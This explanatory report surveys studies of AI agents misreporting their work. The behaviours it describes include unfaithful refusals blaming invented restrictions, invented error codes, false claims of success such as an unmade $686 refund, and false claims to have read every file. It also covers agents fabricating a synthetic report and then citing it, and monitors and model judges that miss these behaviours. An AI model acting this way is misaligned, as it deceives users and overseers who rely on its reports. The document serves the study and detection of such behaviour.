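Sethi and colleagues call such replies unfaithful refusals. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models, all now old, and these refusals were rare even with the added instruction. They are also hard for a user to spot. A user who believes the false explanation may ask for permission instead of trying again, and the operator may never learn that the tool is broken.

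Singh proposes flagging responses that mention privacy, authorization or similar restrictions after a tool returns unusable data. Among the 396 responses to the neutral prompt, this rule produced no false alarms but missed the only response it should have flagged. That response attributed the failure to the limits of the model's functions, an explanation that the list of suspicious phrases didn't cover.

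An operator's rules can also leave a model with no honest reply. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), from researchers at JPMorgan Chase, describes agents that must stay in character, protect data and never send the user elsewhere. When one of their tools fails, an honest explanation may break one of these rules. The agents in the study invented error codes instead, and kept fabricating once they had started. An instruction to be honest may not help unless the operator also allows the agent to say that something is broken.

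### Claiming success after a failure

An agent may also claim to have completed a task when it hasn't. Advani (2026) calls this false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, a study of 9,876 customer-service runs by models from eight families. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database contains no such change.

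The agents failed in 1,730 runs. They reported success in 616 of these (36%) and failure in 753 (44%), while the other 361 were unclear. False reports of success therefore made up about 6% of all runs. The share of failed runs reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Its written reasoning may accurately record this flawed process.

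False success was much rarer in telecom tasks (3% of failures) than in airline (45%) or retail (47%) tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the result independently, which may explain the difference. However, telecom was the only domain with such a check, and it may have differed in other ways.

#### Why model judges miss it

Advani then asked five language models to judge whether the agents had completed their tasks. The main measure was how often a judge rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one. Chance is 0.5, and the best judge scored 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help, as the best score was then 0.63. A simple classifier based on the words in the run scored about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen.

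The judges seemed to rely on confident language at the end of a conversation. They also rated conversations as more likely to be failures when the agent admitted failing than when it falsely claimed success. Advani treats this as getting the distinction backwards, but the agent had failed in both cases, so the result may only mean that a failure is easier to recognize when the agent admits it.

The practical comparison exaggerates the classifier's advantage. When each method flagged 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of false successes and the best judge found 13%, but the published figures imply that these results come from different test sets. Nearly half of the runs in the judges' set were false successes, so flagging 10% of runs could find at most about 21% of them. In the classifier's set, false successes were rare enough that flagging 10% of runs could have found them all.

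The classifier's score fell to about 0.67 to 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. At the 10% setting, half of its flags were false alarms. Checking whether the refund exists is more reliable than either method.

#### Claiming to have read everything

Whether a claim that something is missing can be trusted depends on how thoroughly the agent looked. If the agent opened only half of the files, its statement that "none of these files names the director" is weak evidence that the name is missing.

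Smyth and colleagues gave agents sets of files to review, such as a payments service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. All the files fit within each model's input limit. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool's output.

By this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). In 53% of those runs they falsely claimed to have read everything, in 27% they didn't mention the gap, and in 20% they admitted it. The combined share of false claims and omissions ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

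The files also contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

Smyth and colleagues built the tasks to be demanding and developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus, so the rates may not apply to ordinary work. The rates do show that current models often misreport their own work, even without a broken tool or an impossible request.

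### Developers' tests with missing inputs

Developers run similar tests before they release a model. For GPT-5, OpenAI removed images from questions about charts, disabled browsing tools or made them return errors, and put obstacles in coding tasks. The table shows how often each model gave a deceptive response:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Image missing | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing tool broken | 61% | 11% |
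| Obstacle in a coding task | 47% | 17% |

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on partly or completely impossible tasks and rewarded it for reporting that it couldn't complete them. These tasks included broken tools, missing inputs and coding obstacles, so the tests used problems very similar to those in training. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of unanswerable questions by Kirichenko and colleagues, the model's abstention rate rose only from 44% to 53%.

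OpenAI reused these deception tests for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In that model's system card, OpenAI also added tests for other behaviors it had seen in GPT-5.1 Thinking, including using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations.

One of the tests for GPT-6 Astra used a task that would normally need a search, but made the search tool unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra did. On coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. Both comparisons used the models' highest reasoning setting and left out the standard instructions that discourage such behavior in OpenAI's products.

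OpenAI also had both models continue 54,218 real coding tasks from inside the company. A monitor flagged low-severity problems, such as overstated confidence and false claims of success, in 13.6% of Astra's runs and 19.5% of Sol's. This is probably a real improvement, since Astra also did better on the direct tests. But the monitor judged the runs by their written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less, so the true difference could be smaller.

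Good results on these tests don't guarantee accurate reports elsewhere. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models after introducing the training for honest admissions, yet Smyth and colleagues found the models misleading in 94% of their incomplete reviews. This may be because a missing image is obvious, while an agent that skips a few files has to keep track of what it has left undone. Smyth and colleagues didn't test Astra.

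Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic now measures false claims of completion in its system cards. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A subagent is a second agent that does part of the work and reports back to the first.

### How a guess loses its caveat

Suppose a subagent reports, "The director is probably Bong Joon-ho, but no passage confirms it." The main agent records this as "Director: Bong Joon-ho". A third component looks up his birth year, finds 1969 and cites a biography. The final report has a genuine citation for the birth year but doesn't show that the director's identity was a guess.

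A caveat can disappear without any of these components inventing anything. A summary may be too short to include it, or a form may have a field for the director's name but none for whether the name was retrieved or guessed. In a hypothetical pipeline where each of three handoffs independently keeps the caveat 80% of the time, it reaches the reader only about 51% of the time. Without the caveat, a guess with a 60% chance of being right looks the same as a fact from a passage.

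An agent can even create a source for its own guess. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* describes agents that couldn't obtain the data they needed, wrote a synthetic report, and then read and analyzed it. The log shows that the agent read a real file, so its claims would pass a check that only tests whether each one has a source. By contrast, Search-R1's invented findings appeared in no tool output, so comparing its reasoning with the log would have exposed them.

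In the closest measurement, Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents in half of the runs and prohibiting them in the other half. Requiring subagents made the agents more likely to read something from every file. But when a review was still incomplete, the agents did not disclose the gap in the final report in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. This share was higher with subagents for the Claude models and close to 100% either way for the GPT models.

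This doesn't show that caveats disappeared between agents. The researchers compared the final report with the files read, which can't rule out that a subagent never mentioned the gap to the main agent. The reviews that remained incomplete with subagents may also have been the harder ones. A direct test would give one component a clearly marked guess and count how often the final report still marks it as a guess.

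#### Keeping the quote with the claim

*MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a research assistant designed to limit this kind of loss. Munin uses a research group's own collection of papers to answer questions. For longer reports, it divides the question into sub-questions and marks each as open, resolved or unresolvable.

Every note in Munin has separate fields for the claim, its value and unit, a supporting quote, the source and the sub-question it answers. Information can lose detail at each step from quote to note to section to report, so Munin writes the report from the original quotes instead of from summaries of them. It can list unresolved sub-questions for the user, and each citation records whether the system read the full paper, the abstract or only a snippet.

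For the *Parasite* question, a note naming Bong would need a quote that connects him with the film. If the system had no such quote, the empty field would remain visible to the component that writes the answer. Fischer and colleagues give reasons for this design but don't measure how many caveats it preserves.

### Papers that do not exist

Fischer and colleagues also tested whether Munin would accept references to papers that don't exist. Of their 100 requests, 80 gave a nonexistent DOI, the identifier publishers assign to a paper, and 20 described an invented paper by its title and claim. Munin could search the web as well as its own collection.

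Munin correctly refused 98 of the 100 requests with Qwen3.6, a small open model, all 100 with Qwen3.8, and 72 with gpt-oss-20b. In 20 of the other 28 cases, gpt-oss-20b stopped without writing a final message, so it didn't invent a citation, but it didn't tell the user anything either.

Fischer and colleagues report no "confabulated local citations" in any of the 300 runs. The category covers only citations whose DOI belongs to a real paper in Munin's collection, so the result shows that Munin never presented one of those papers as the one requested. It doesn't rule out invented DOIs that match nothing in the collection. Six of the 300 responses were separately classified as possible confabulations.

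The test supplied the false reference in the question, and a system that correctly rejects a user's nonexistent paper might still invent one when asked to support its own claim. The test also didn't include the same models without Munin, so it doesn't show how much of the result comes from Munin's design.

Another experiment tested Munin on 50 questions with the source paper in the collection and again after removing it, with web access turned off. Once the paper was removed, Munin abstained on 80% to 89% of the questions it had first answered correctly, depending on the model. It also abstained often when the paper was available. With Qwen3.8, it abstained on 42% of all the questions with the paper and 92% without it.

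### What a user can check

A user can check a quotation by searching the source for it and reading the text around it. This exposes an invented quote, but a real quote can still fail to support the claim. Munin's reading tool has to quote a supporting sentence or report that it found nothing, and it still misread the source in about 9% of its positive answers. The quote should establish the relation that the question asks about, not just mention the right person.

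Fischer and colleagues warn that a model may supply a DOI that belongs to a real paper, but not the one the user wanted. The system then reads and quotes that paper accurately, so every later check succeeds. Comparing the two papers' titles is an easy way to catch this.

Each hop needs a source. The answer "1969" needs one that names Bong as the director and one that gives his birth year. A single citation at the end of an answer often covers only the last hop, here the birth year.

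Automatic checks can also miss support that exists. Fischer and colleagues used a small model to compare each claim in Munin's answers with one passage at a time. It found support for 54% to 63% of the claims with the two Qwen models, compared with 28% to 29% when those models received only five retrieved documents. But this method counts a claim as unsupported if it needs two passages together, which is a serious problem for multi-hop answers. Checking each hop separately, as StepGap does, avoids some of these errors.

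The checker also needs everything the system retrieved. In an earlier version of the same test, the logs left out passages from two of Munin's tools, and the improvement over simple retrieval disappeared. A claim can therefore look unsupported because of a gap in the log.

"Not found" can mean several things. Munin's reading tool reports whether the paper doesn't contain the answer, the tool couldn't read the paper, the paper is outside the selected part of the collection, the tool couldn't obtain the paper, or the reference matches several papers. Only the first result is evidence that the answer isn't in the paper. From the others, the user can see what to fix.

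For the *Parasite* question, a useful record might look like this:

| Hop | Result | Support | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed *Parasite*? | Bong Joon-ho | None (recalled from memory) | One search timed out; another found no passage naming the director |
| When was Bong born? | 1969 | Quote from the birth-year passage | None |

The software should list the failed attempts from the tool log, since a model may misreport them. It should also list the files the system opened whenever the answer depends on something being absent. For an action such as a refund, the user should check the account itself.

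None of these records shows how the model reasoned. A user who can rerun the question can learn a little by removing the director passage and asking again. If the model still answers 1969 without mentioning that the passage is missing, it can produce that answer without the passage, even though the steps it first reported cited it.
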